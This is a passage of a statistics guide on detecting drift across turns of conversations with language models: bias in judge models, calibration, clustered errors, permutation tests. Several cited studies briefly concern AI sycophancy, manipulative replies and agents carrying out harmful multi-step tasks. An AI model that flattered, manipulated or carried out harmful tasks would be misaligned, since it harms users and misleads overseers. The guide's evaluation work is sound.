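Showing a judge the turn number may also influence its scores, perhaps because it associates long conversations with failure. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, in which eight judges scored the same 20 texts with and without an added note. The note described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number, from 1 to 4, and a made-up earlier score below the pass mark. Seven judges gave lower scores with the note. Claude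 Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.71 on a five-point scale, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

The note always included an earlier score, which may explain most of the effect, so the experiment doesn't isolate the influence of the attempt number. In a follow-up test on one judge and task, telling the judge to ignore the note did not reduce the effect, so a warning may not be enough. It is safer to remove turn numbers, timestamps and arm names from the prompt than to ask the judge to disregard them.

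Finally, the transcript the judge reads grows with each turn. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge read each conversation up to turn N and classified only the reply at turn N. The study used the same judge and instructions at all five turns in 300 conversations, which is good practice. But the judge read one exchange to classify the first reply and five to classify the last, so if its error rate changed with transcript length, that could still contribute to the measured trend.

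An analyst can keep the judge's context constant by always showing it the standing rule, the latest user message and the reply. This works for a rule about length or format, but the judge needs to see turn 3 to detect a reply that contradicts it. In that case, the analyst can add the relevant earlier exchange and keep the amount of other text roughly constant. Removing too much context can also lower the judge's agreement with human grading. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a judge agreed with human grading on 94% of answers when its input included a transcript and on 90% without it, even though the grading rules never mentioned the transcript. The comparison used only 93 answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

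An analyst can also test the effect of transcript length without human labels, by taking replies that make sense on their own and having the judge score each one twice, once after a short transcript and once after a long one. The reply is identical, so its true label is the same, and any consistent difference between the verdicts comes from the judge.

### Evidence on accuracy by turn

There is little direct evidence on whether judges become less accurate at later turns. Studies usually report a single figure for agreement with people. *ToolTurns* (2026) found that every agent it tested scored lower on both follow-up requests than on the first request. Its judge agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *ConvoDrift* (2026) reports a higher kappa, 0.888, for whether the tone of a conversation changed. A judge could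 reach pooled figures like these while being reliable on opening turns and poor on late ones.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can find a flawed turn in a conversation. It uses generated pairs of conversations about the same document, with a single flaw, such as forgetting an early instruction, in one turn of one conversation. A judge earned credit only if it named the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The ratings of 21 judges ranged from 762 to 1,959 on the Elo scale used in chess, so the choice of judge matters a lot for finding a bad turn. The ratings combine flaws from all positions, but the benchmark records where each flaw is, so splitting the results by position would show whether judges miss late flaws more often.

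*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on edited transcripts of agents carrying out harmful multi-step tasks. The researchers edited 16 transcripts to violate the grading criteria and 16 to satisfy them. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of the 16 violations and 15 of the 16 satisfactory transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro erred more often on the satisfactory transcripts, recognising 12 of them and 14 of the violations. With so few cases, the 95% interval for Claude's 11 out of 16 runs from about 44% to 86%. The judges scored whole transcripts, so the results cannot show how accuracy changes within one.

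Evidence on how length affects a judge's accuracy is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared judges' accuracy on shorter and longer outputs in six datasets and found no general decline. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) found that models inferred a user's hidden goal more accurately from longer transcripts. We can't infer from either result how well a judge scores the twentieth reply in a conversation.

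Ambiguity may affect the judge's accuracy more than length does. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn independently, and the judge matched the most common human label more often when the people agreed. If late turns are harder for people to classify, the judge will probably make more errors on them too. Even when all five people agreed, the judge matched them 93% of the time on yes-or-no labels but only 63% on a rating scale, which is a reason to prefer yes-or-no questions.

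### Calibration by turn

Published accuracy figures aren't enough, so a study of drift needs its own human labels from early, middle and late turns. Labellers should see the replies in random order, without knowing the turn number. The analyst can then estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity at each stage and use those values to correct the scores for that stage.

Detecting a change in the judge takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.97 to 0.92, an analyst needs about 320 compliant replies from early turns and another 320 from late turns. With 100 from each, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the analyst could easily miss a five-point fall. Fiedler similarly notes that finding no clear difference in J between models is necessary before sharing a calibration, but does not prove that sharing is safe.

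Lee and colleagues suggest how to divide a fixed number of labels between compliant replies and violations:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

In the invented example, this gives about seven compliant replies for every violation at turn 1 and three at turn 20. But nobody knows which replies are violations until someone has labelled them, and a random sample of 200 replies from turn 1 would contain only about ten violations.

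A common shortcut is to label mostly replies that the judge has flagged. This finds violations quickly but can badly distort estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the true values are 0.90 and 0.97, and people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies from turn 1. Counting the results directly would give, on average, a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.72. Weighting each labelled reply by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects the distortion. In this example, an unflagged reply would count about 12.6 times as much as a flagged one.

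Human labels can also be missing for reasons outside the analyst's control. Users may rate only some replies, and annotators may skip long transcripts. If people label every compliant reply at turn 20 but only half of the violations, the violation rate among the labelled replies will be 7.8% instead of 14.5%, and most of the drift will disappear from the estimate.

Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, analysed an estimator for this situation. For each reply, it calculates

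m + R × (Y − m)/π

and averages the results. Here m is the predicted human label, which could be based on the judge's verdict and the turn. R is 1 if a human label Y exists and 0 if it does not, and π is the estimated chance that it exists. The prediction fills the gaps, and the available labels correct its errors.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it is accurate if either the predictions or the estimated chances of having a label are right. It still requires that the recorded information explains why labels are missing. If users skip ratings because of frustration that the data don't record, the estimate may still be biased. Zeng and colleagues also calculate the standard error by user, because several ratings from one person are not independent.

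### Repeated calls and several judges

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict is a cheaper way to improve it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. It took 11 calls for a majority vote to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time on average, and 15 calls for the least stable questions.

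These numbers may not apply to scoring turns. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the judges had little basis for choosing between them, and half of the questions had a disagreement rate of about 5% or less. The order of the two answers also varied at random, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. Most importantly, the standard of comparison was the judge's own majority verdict. Eleven calls may reliably establish the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict can still be wrong.

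Repeated calls help only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the errors of different calls have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of K calls is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

where σ² is the error variance of a single call. The second term shrinks as K grows, but the first remains.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation on 419 difficult pairs of answers. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five calls reduce the error variance by only 4%. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge rose from 46.3% with one call to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

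Yang and colleagues also replaced judges with newer or larger versions. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on the difficult pairs from 46.3% to 61.7%, but no MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before it. No judge was best on all four datasets. A newer judge is therefore not always better, and replacing a judge during a study means scoring all the earlier turns again.

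Taken at face value, the results from Dev and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.5 a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.94, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.88 and 0.75. J is 0.625 for both. At a true violation rate of 5%, Claude would report 9% and Gemini 28%, but both would measure the 9.5-point rise in the invented example as 5.9 points. If Claude scored the early turns and Gemini the late ones, a model whose true rate stayed at 5% would appear to get worse by almost 19 points.

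Judges may also disagree about the drift itself. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied a similar problem in comparisons between models, using 350,000 judgments by nine judges. Part of the variation came from judges favouring different models, and only adding judges reduces this part. On one benchmark, 30 questions scored by two judges were as reliable as 77 questions scored by one, and a single judge could not reach a slightly higher reliability with any number of questions.

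The same algebra applies with turns in place of models. If some judges score late replies more harshly than others do, running more conversations makes one judge's drift estimate more precise but does not show whether another judge would give a similar estimate. A study can score a random subset of early and late turns with two or three judges from different providers and report each judge's drift estimate. Reporting only the average of their scores would hide any disagreement. If all the judges share a bias against late replies, their estimates will show the same false drift, and only the human labels can reveal it.

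Anand also describes how caching can make a judge look perfectly consistent. A server between the researcher and the models had stored earlier responses, so 99.8% of the repeated calls initially returned an exact copy of the first answer. Researchers can detect this by checking that each response has its own identifier.

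## Allowing for dependence between turns

Even with perfect labels, the 2,000 turns in the invented example contain less information about the model's overall violation rate than 2,000 turns from separate conversations would. Turns in the same conversation share a user, a topic and a history, so their scores tend to be similar. The usual standard error is calculated as if turns were independent, so it can be several times too small. However, the same dependence can make estimates of how behaviour changes within a conversation more precise.

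### Lasting differences and carry-over

Some conversations go badly from start to finish, perhaps because the user is argumentative or the topic makes the model more likely to break the rule throughout. These lasting differences between conversations make turns within the same conversation similar, even when they are far apart. The within-conversation correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if turns from the same conversation are no more alike than turns from different ones, and 1 if all the turns in each conversation have the same score.

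Carry-over links a turn mainly to the ones just before it. A model reads its own earlier replies, so an overlong reply at turn 7 may encourage another at turn 8. The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between measurements one turn apart. If it is 0.3 and each turn depends only on the previous one, the correlation falls to 0.09 for turns two apart and 0.027 for turns three apart. A judge that scores a whole conversation in one context can also introduce carry-over between its scores.

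To identify the kind of dependence, an analyst can correlate turn 5 with turns 6, 10 and 15 across all conversations. A correlation that stays level suggests lasting differences between conversations, and one that fades suggests carry-over between turns. Calculating the autocorrelation separately within each conversation can be misleading, because it subtracts the conversation's own average and so removes the lasting difference. In the invented example, which assumes that all the dependence is lasting, separate calculations would give about −0.05 on average, although the correlation between neighbouring turns is 0.3.

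Carry-over can also be negative. Pouw and Holler (2022) found a negative lag-1 autocorrelation in the timing of turns in telephone calls, so a slower response than usual tended to come before a faster one. If a model's scores alternated like this, the usual standard error of their average would be too large.

### The design effect

Suppose a conversation has T turns, each score has variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of T variances and T(T − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

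Var(sum) = Tσ² + T(T − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by T² gives the variance of the conversation's average score:

Var(average) = (σ²/T) × [1 + (T − 1)ρ]

If the turns were independent, the variance would be σ²/T. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance. The effective sample size is the total number of turns divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent turns that would give the same information.

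In the invented example, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 turns are equivalent to about 299 independent turns for estimating the overall violation rate. The standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. Around the expected rate of 9.75%, the 95% interval runs from 6.4% to 13.1%, whereas the usual formula gives 8.5% to 11.0%.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for real data. In the care sessions with older adults, all the drift occurred in 36% of the sessions. If we treat the sessions as equally long, fitting a beta-binomial model, a standard model for clustered yes-or-no data, gives a correlation of roughly 0.3.

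Much smaller correlations matter when conversations are long. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that even very small correlations can cause large errors when clusters are big. With 200 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.02 between turns, the design effect is about 5.

This formula assumes that distant turns are as alike as neighbouring ones. If carry-over is the only source of dependence, the effective sample size for an average of n turns is approximately

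n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the lag-1 autocorrelation. With r = 0.3, the 2,000 turns would count as about 1,100. The correlation between neighbouring turns is therefore not enough to determine the effective sample size.

### Changes within a conversation

Now suppose the question is how much the violation rate changes between turn 1 and turn 20 of the same 100 conversations. Let v₁ and v₂₀ be the variances of a single score at those turns, each equal to p(1 − p). The standard error of the change is

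√[(v₁ + v₂₀ − 2ρ√(v₁v₂₀))/100]

Here v₁ is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and v₂₀ is 0.145 × 0.855 = 0.124. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. Treating the turns as independent drops the last term and gives a standard error of 4.1 points. A study that used separate sets of conversations for the two turns would need about 137 conversations in each set to reach 3.5 points.

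MacKinnon and colleagues point out that the design effect depends on ρ, the correlation between the observations' contributions to the estimate, which can differ from the correlation between the raw outcomes. When we estimate an overall rate, every turn contributes in the same direction, so a conversation's lasting tendency adds up across turns. When we estimate the change from turn 1 to turn 20, we subtract one from the other, so most of that tendency cancels out.

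| Invented example, with different kinds of dependence | Correlation between turns 1 and 20 | Effective sample size for the overall rate | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent turns | 0 | 2,000 | 4.1 points |
| Lasting differences, ρ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 299 | 3.5 points |
| Carry-over only, r = 0.3 | Almost 0 | About 1,100 | 4.1 points |

Carry-over does not help with this comparison because it has faded long before turn 20.

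Lasting differences between conversations also add error when two models are compared on separate sets of conversations. If a second model has 100 conversations with a similar violation rate, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 2.4 points, compared with 0.9 if turns were independent. Giving both models the same user messages may recover some precision, since the same conversations will tend to be difficult for both. If the two models' conversation averages have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.7 points.

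### One summary per conversation

The simplest remedy is to reduce each conversation to one number before testing. For an overall rate, that number is the share of the conversation's turns that contain a violation. The analyst then has 100 independent numbers and can use ordinary formulas, which give the correct standard error of 1.7 points.

For drift, the summary has to measure change, for example as the violation rate in turns 11 to 20 minus the rate in turns 1 to 10. In the invented example, this difference averages 5 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Because it uses all the turns, it gives stronger evidence than comparing turns 1 and 20 alone. The estimate is more than four standard errors from zero, compared with fewer than three for the two-turn comparison.

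Another option is to fit a straight line to each conversation and analyse the slopes. Vossoughi, Ayatollahi and colleagues (2012), in *On summary measure analysis of linear trend repeated measures data*, use slopes to test for change over time and averages to compare groups. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* warns that summaries discard information and that slopes from only a few measurements are imprecise. In its example, each rat is measured only three times, so one slip can change a rat's slope dramatically.

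When conversations differ in length, how to weight them depends on whether the study is about a typical conversation or a typical turn. Averaging the conversation summaries gives every conversation equal weight, whereas pooling the turns gives longer conversations more weight. If long conversations have higher violation rates, pooling will give the higher figure.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

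An analyst can also keep the individual turns and correct the standard error. To do this for an overall rate, subtract the rate from every score, add up the results within each conversation, and square each total:

standard error = √[Σ (conversation total)²] / number of turns

In the invented example, a conversation with no violations has a total of 0 − 20 × 0.0975 = −1.95, and one with six violations has a total of 4.05. If turns are positively correlated, more conversations have large totals, and the standard error grows. The calculation works for both lasting differences and carry-over because the analyst does not have to specify how the correlation changes with the distance between turns. It assumes that the conversations are independent.

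Economists were using this method long before it was common in language-model evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended it for benchmarks with groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the usual standard error of 0.44. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which contains translations of the same maths problems, and 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H. Repeated answers to the same prompt need similar treatment. *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses* reanalysed a medical study and found that ignoring the correlation between repeated answers led to misleading claims of significance.

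Some analysts instead subtract each conversation's average and then treat the turns as independent. This removes a tendency that affects every turn equally, but dependence remains if the tendency affects some turns more than others. For example, a user's hostility may affect replies about personal matters more than replies about spreadsheets. MacKinnon and colleagues therefore advise using cluster-robust standard errors even after this adjustment.

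They also describe a version that leaves out one cluster at a time. The analyst recalculates the result without conversation 1, then without conversation 2, and so on, and calculates the standard error from how much the results vary. This version is usually more reliable than the standard one, and it reveals any single conversation that has a large influence on the result.

### Resampling whole conversations

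The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. In the invented example, a program draws 100 conversations at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, and keeps all 20 turns of every conversation it draws. It then calculates the violation rate, the slope or another result. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

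Drawing individual turns instead of whole conversations would break up the conversations and again give a standard error that is too small. If two arms use the same scripts, the program should draw each matched pair of conversations together to keep the benefit of matching.

Resampling is useful for results whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as a ratio of late to early violations or a rate corrected for judge error. For the corrected rate, the program must also resample the calibration data.

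### Random effects

A random-effects model describes the differences between conversations directly. For a score y at turn t of conversation c, a simple version is

y = μ + u_c + e

where μ is the overall average, u_c is the lasting tendency of the conversation and e is the remaining variation at that turn. If u_c has variance τ² and e has variance ω², then ρ = τ²/(τ² + ω²). For yes-or-no scores, analysts usually put u_c on the scale of the log-odds, so this ratio no longer equals the correlation between the scores themselves.

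The model estimates how much conversations differ, which the other remedies do not estimate directly. It can also handle conversations of unequal length. But its simple form assumes that all pairs of turns within a conversation are equally correlated. The model needs another term if there is also carry-over between turns, and a separate slope for each conversation if conversations change at different speeds.

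Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that the model gives the same standard error as Miller's formula when its assumption of equal correlation holds, so if the two disagree, the assumption may be wrong. In simulations with 250 clusters of yes-or-no scores, the clustered standard error was on average between 1.4 and 2.1 times the usual one, depending on cluster size and the strength of the dependence.

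In an early version of these simulations, the random-effects model estimated the variance between clusters as exactly zero, although the data contained weak clustering. With that estimate, the model is equivalent to one that assumes independent observations, and an analyst who looks only at the standard error may not notice. Checking the estimated variance and comparing the standard error with a cluster-robust one can reveal the problem.

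Leaving out part of the dependence structure can also overstate the uncertainty of a result. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 shared questions in 14 subjects. With a random effect for subject only, the standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, because the analysis then accounted for all six models having answered the same questions. A study that gives two models the same scripted conversations needs an effect for each scripted turn as well as one for each conversation.

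### Few conversations or few users

Cluster-robust standard errors and the bootstrap estimate uncertainty from the differences between clusters. With few clusters, these estimates rest on little information, and the standard errors are often too small. MacKinnon and colleagues expect reliable results from 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations each, unless something else is wrong. They are much more cautious when there are few clusters or when a few contain most of the data.

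Using the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters helps somewhat. A 95% interval then extends 1.98 standard errors on either side of the estimate for 100 clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.78 for five. The wider interval allows for uncertainty in the standard error but does not correct the standard error if one cluster dominates. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely running a wild cluster bootstrap as well, which keeps every cluster in the sample and randomly flips the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together.

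Conversations with the same user may be alike, so the number of conversations can overstate how much independent data there is. Suppose five users each supplied 20 of the 100 conversations in the invented example. If the averages of two conversations with the same user had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error of the overall rate would rise from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Clustering by conversation would still give about 1.7. Clustering by user would account for the dependence, but it would estimate the uncertainty from only five users. Resampling users does not solve this problem, because drawing five users with replacement can produce only 126 different combinations.

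Simulated users raise the same issue. If ten scripts are run ten times each, the 100 resulting conversations still cover only ten scripts. The repeated runs are useful evidence for a conclusion about those particular scripts, but for a conclusion about users or topics in general, the script should be the cluster.

In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran a 12-turn conversation with each of nine simulated personas under each of three policies. This produced 324 turns in 27 conversations, but only nine independent sets for comparing the policies. They gave each conversation a single score and used an exact sign-flip test. If two policies are equally good, each persona's difference in score is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test compares the observed average difference with the averages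 from all 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/512, or about 0.004, when all nine differences have the same sign. The test works with so few personas because it does not estimate a standard error, but nine invented personas are still a narrow basis for conclusions about real users.

Conversations can also share questions. If all 100 use the same question at turn 20, an unusually difficult one will raise the violation rate in all of them. Two-way clustering allows for this by adding the variance from clustering by conversation to the variance from clustering by question, then subtracting the part counted twice. MacKinnon and colleagues note that its theory is less settled than that of one-way clustering. Two-way clustering also cannot separate drift from difficulty if each question appears at only one turn.

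### Evidence from real conversations

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this problem in conversations with language models. The study covers 11,639 turns from 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini or Claude. Schessl calculated 66 metrics for each turn and looked for correlations with three yes-or-no labels supplied by Claude Opus 4.6. One label recorded whether the model's reply was manipulative.

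The metrics' average lag-1 autocorrelations ranged from 0.057 to 0.928. Autocorrelation was lowest for the distance between the embeddings of successive turns and highest for running totals, which contain all the earlier values. It was almost as high for averages over the last 20 turns, since two successive averages share 19 turns. Smoothing one metric raised its correlation with a label from 0.08 to 0.16, but also raised its autocorrelation from 0.06 to 0.70.

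Schessl first used a test that treated all turns as independent and found 81 significant associations after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each association then had to pass two further tests. One reduced the sample size with the formula n(1 − r)/(1 + r), and the other resampled whole conversations. Of the 81 associations, 34 (42%) failed at least one of these two tests.

To check whether findings that passed the stricter tests were more likely to replicate, Schessl repeated the analysis on 152 conversations and tested the results on the other 50. Of the 44 findings that had passed the stricter tests, 25 (57%) replicated. Of the 30 that had passed only the ordinary test, nine (30%) did. Schessl also surveyed 30 papers that reported statistics on turns and found that 26 made no correction for dependence.

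The article's conclusion describes the lost 42% as artefacts, but a real effect can also fail a stricter test if there are too few data to confirm it. Of the 30 findings that passed only the ordinary test, nine replicated in the same direction. If all 30 had been false, we would expect fewer than one to do so by chance. Because the metrics overlap, the nine replications are not independent, but some of the lost findings were probably real.

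The first of the two stricter tests also uses the wrong formula. n(1 − r)/(1 + r) gives the effective sample size for an average. A correlation between two series depends on the autocorrelation of both:

n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂)

Here r₁ is the autocorrelation of the metric and r₂ is the autocorrelation of the label. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace this formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. The formula assumes that each value depends only on the one before. It also assumes that the two series are unrelated, which is the hypothesis being tested.

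For the metric with an autocorrelation of 0.928, Schessl's formula reduces 11,639 turns to 435. The two-series formula would give about 4,300 if the label had an autocorrelation of 0.5, and all 11,639 if it had none. The two formulas agree only if the label's autocorrelation is 1. Schessl's correction is therefore too severe for most labels, and some of the 34 findings may have failed only for this reason.

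Afyouni and colleagues used brain scans to correlate activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's, where any relationship must be due to chance. The ordinary test found 40 significant correlations, and their own more general correction left three. But the correction made practically no difference for a region with almost no autocorrelation.

For the manipulation label, nine of 20 findings (45%) did not survive among metrics with an average autocorrelation of 0.21 or less, compared with eight of 24 (33%) among those at 0.35 or more. These results do not support Schessl's claim that autocorrelation is the decisive factor in whether a finding survives. Lasting differences between conversations may explain the losses among the metrics with low autocorrelation. Resampling whole conversations accounts for these differences, but Schessl's autocorrelation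 values exclude them because they were calculated within each conversation.

At least one reported p-value is also inconsistent with the stated method, which takes the larger of two tests' p-values. For a correlation of 0.018 and an effective sample size of 779, the first test gives about 0.62, but the article lists a final value of 0.344.

Ignoring dependence can understate significance as well as exaggerate it. In the invented example, treating the turns as independent makes the standard error of the change from turn 1 to turn 20 too large. Ignoring negative autocorrelation can likewise make the standard error of an average too large.

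Schessl also recommends analysing the change from one turn to the next instead of the level, because this reduced the autocorrelation of one running total from 0.93 to 0.12. This can waste data when drift is gradual. The average change in a 20-turn conversation is the last score minus the first, divided by 19, so the 18 turns in between don't affect it.

The small number of users is a more basic limitation. Resampling conversations does not account for similarities between conversations with the same person, and the 50 conversations in the replication came from the same five users. The replication rates therefore cannot show whether the findings would hold for other people.

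Schessl accepts that other collections of conversations could give a higher or lower figure than 42%. Even within Schessl's collection, the share of findings lost for the manipulation label ranged from 0% to 100% across 12 categories of metric, though ten categories contained four findings or fewer. Other researchers cannot check the figure on the same data, because Schessl has kept the conversations private to protect the participants.

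## Testing each turn against the start

The most direct way to look for drift is to compare every later turn with the first. The analyst subtracts each conversation's score at turn 1 from its score at each later turn. The analyst then tests whether the average difference at each turn is zero and corrects for the number of tests. If the questions differ in difficulty, each score should instead be compared with a control arm's score at the same turn, as in Şenol's paired comparisons. The other steps stay the same.

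### Comparing two turns

For yes-or-no scores, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the conversations whose score changed. The run of the invented example with 5 violations at turn 1 and 15 at turn 20 could break down like this:

| Invented data | No violation at turn 20 | Violation at turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at turn 1 | 83 | 12 |
| Violation at turn 1 | 2 | 3 |

The score changed in 14 conversations. Without drift, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so the split should look like 14 coin tosses. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting two or fewer heads:

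p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013

A common chi-square approximation gives 0.008. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the exact test because the approximation is unreliable with fewer than about 25 changed pairs. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) also uses the exact test but excludes any comparison with fewer than 20 changed pairs. That rule would exclude this comparison, even though a split of 12 to 2 is fairly strong evidence.

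The analyst can test scores on a scale with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, or with the sign-flip test that Liu, Zheng and colleagues used with their nine personas.

Individual runs vary, but the true rates imply that the violation rate rises by 9.5 points between turns 1 and 20, with a paired standard error of 3.5 points. This gives z = 2.7 and p = 0.007, which would be good evidence of drift if it were the only test.

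### Correcting for 19 tests

When there is no drift, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20. With 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 62%. These tests are not independent because they all use turn 1. If the invented example had no drift, any two comparisons would have a correlation of about 0.5, which would lower the chance to roughly 41%. Mandujano Reyes found the same pattern in simulated comparisons of four models, where six uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests.

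The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 19 comparisons needs a p-value below 0.0026. The p-value for the comparison between turns 1 and 20 is above this threshold, although the drift is real. With 100 conversations, it would fall below the threshold only about 37% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* rejects the correction partly on the mistaken grounds that it assumes independent tests. The correction is still valid when tests are correlated, though it can be stricter than necessary.

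Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. It ranks the 19 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/19, and declares results 1 to i significant. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence. Sharing turn 1 tends to make the comparisons positively correlated, but this alone does not prove that the condition holds. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but with 19 tests it divides every threshold by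 about 3.5.

None of these methods detects the drift if each turn's result matches the true rates:

| Invented example | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 20 | 0.007 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| Turn 19 | 0.010 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 | 0.0053 |
| Turn 18 | 0.014 | 0.0026 | 0.0029 | 0.0079 |
| Turn 17 | 0.019 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 | 0.0105 |

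*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how different models interpret the same stored memories, had a similar result with six tests. Its smallest p-value, 0.010, was above the first threshold of 0.0083, so none of the tests was significant under any of the three methods.

Benjamini–Hochberg often detects more changed turns when many have changed, but it gives less certainty about any particular turn. In *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, Rousselet (2024) simulated 15 comparisons with no effect alongside five with an effect. As the five real effects grew, the chance of a false positive among the other 15 rose well above 5%. Strong drift at turns 15 to 20 could therefore make a false positive at turn 4 more likely.

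Analysts also have to decide which tests to group when correcting for multiple comparisons. Harshavardhan tested three models for a change in stated confidence and corrected the results for each model separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had two significant results, with p-values of 0.029 and 0.036. If we apply Benjamini–Hochberg to all six reported p-values across the three models, neither result is significant.

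*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) points out that an analyst can correct for multiple tests by multiplying the p-value by the number of tests or by dividing the threshold by that number, but should not do both, because that applies the correction twice.

### Flipping whole conversations

Bonferroni and Holm make no use of the correlation between the tests. A permutation test can take it into account by estimating how large the largest of the 19 statistics would be without drift. This is enough to control false positives because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, there is a false positive somewhere only if the largest statistic passes the threshold. The procedure is:

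1. Subtract each conversation's turn-1 score from its 19 later scores.
2. At each turn, divide the average difference by its standard error.
3. Toss a coin for each conversation and, on tails, reverse the signs of all 19 of its differences.
4. Recalculate the 19 statistics and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 5,000 times, counting the original data as one of the repetitions.

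The corrected p-value for a turn is the share of recorded values that are at least as large as that turn's original statistic. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, advise against using raw differences instead of standardised statistics. With raw differences, late turns in the invented example would dominate the maximum because they vary more than early ones.

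Reversing all the signs in a conversation together preserves the dependence between its turns. Groppe, Urbach and Kutas (2011), in *Mass univariate analysis of event-related brain potentials/fields I*, illustrate this with three people and two electrodes. The t statistics are 4.63 and 3.74, and there are eight possible combinations of signs. The largest absolute t statistic reaches 4.63 in only two of them, the original and the one with every sign reversed, so the two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. The article gives the one-sided value, 0.125.

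Neuroscientists often use this approach for measurements over time. In *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, for example, the test flips each participant's whole curve and records the largest t statistic across all time lags. Flipping dependent values one at a time treats them as independent and produces too many false positives. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes this error in comparisons between models.

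If several conversations come from the same user, the analyst should flip their signs together. With five users, there are only 32 sign combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and no result can be significant at the 5% level.

The test assumes that, without drift, a conversation's full set of differences is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. This holds when the reference is a matched control arm and the history has no effect, because swapping the two arms reverses every sign.

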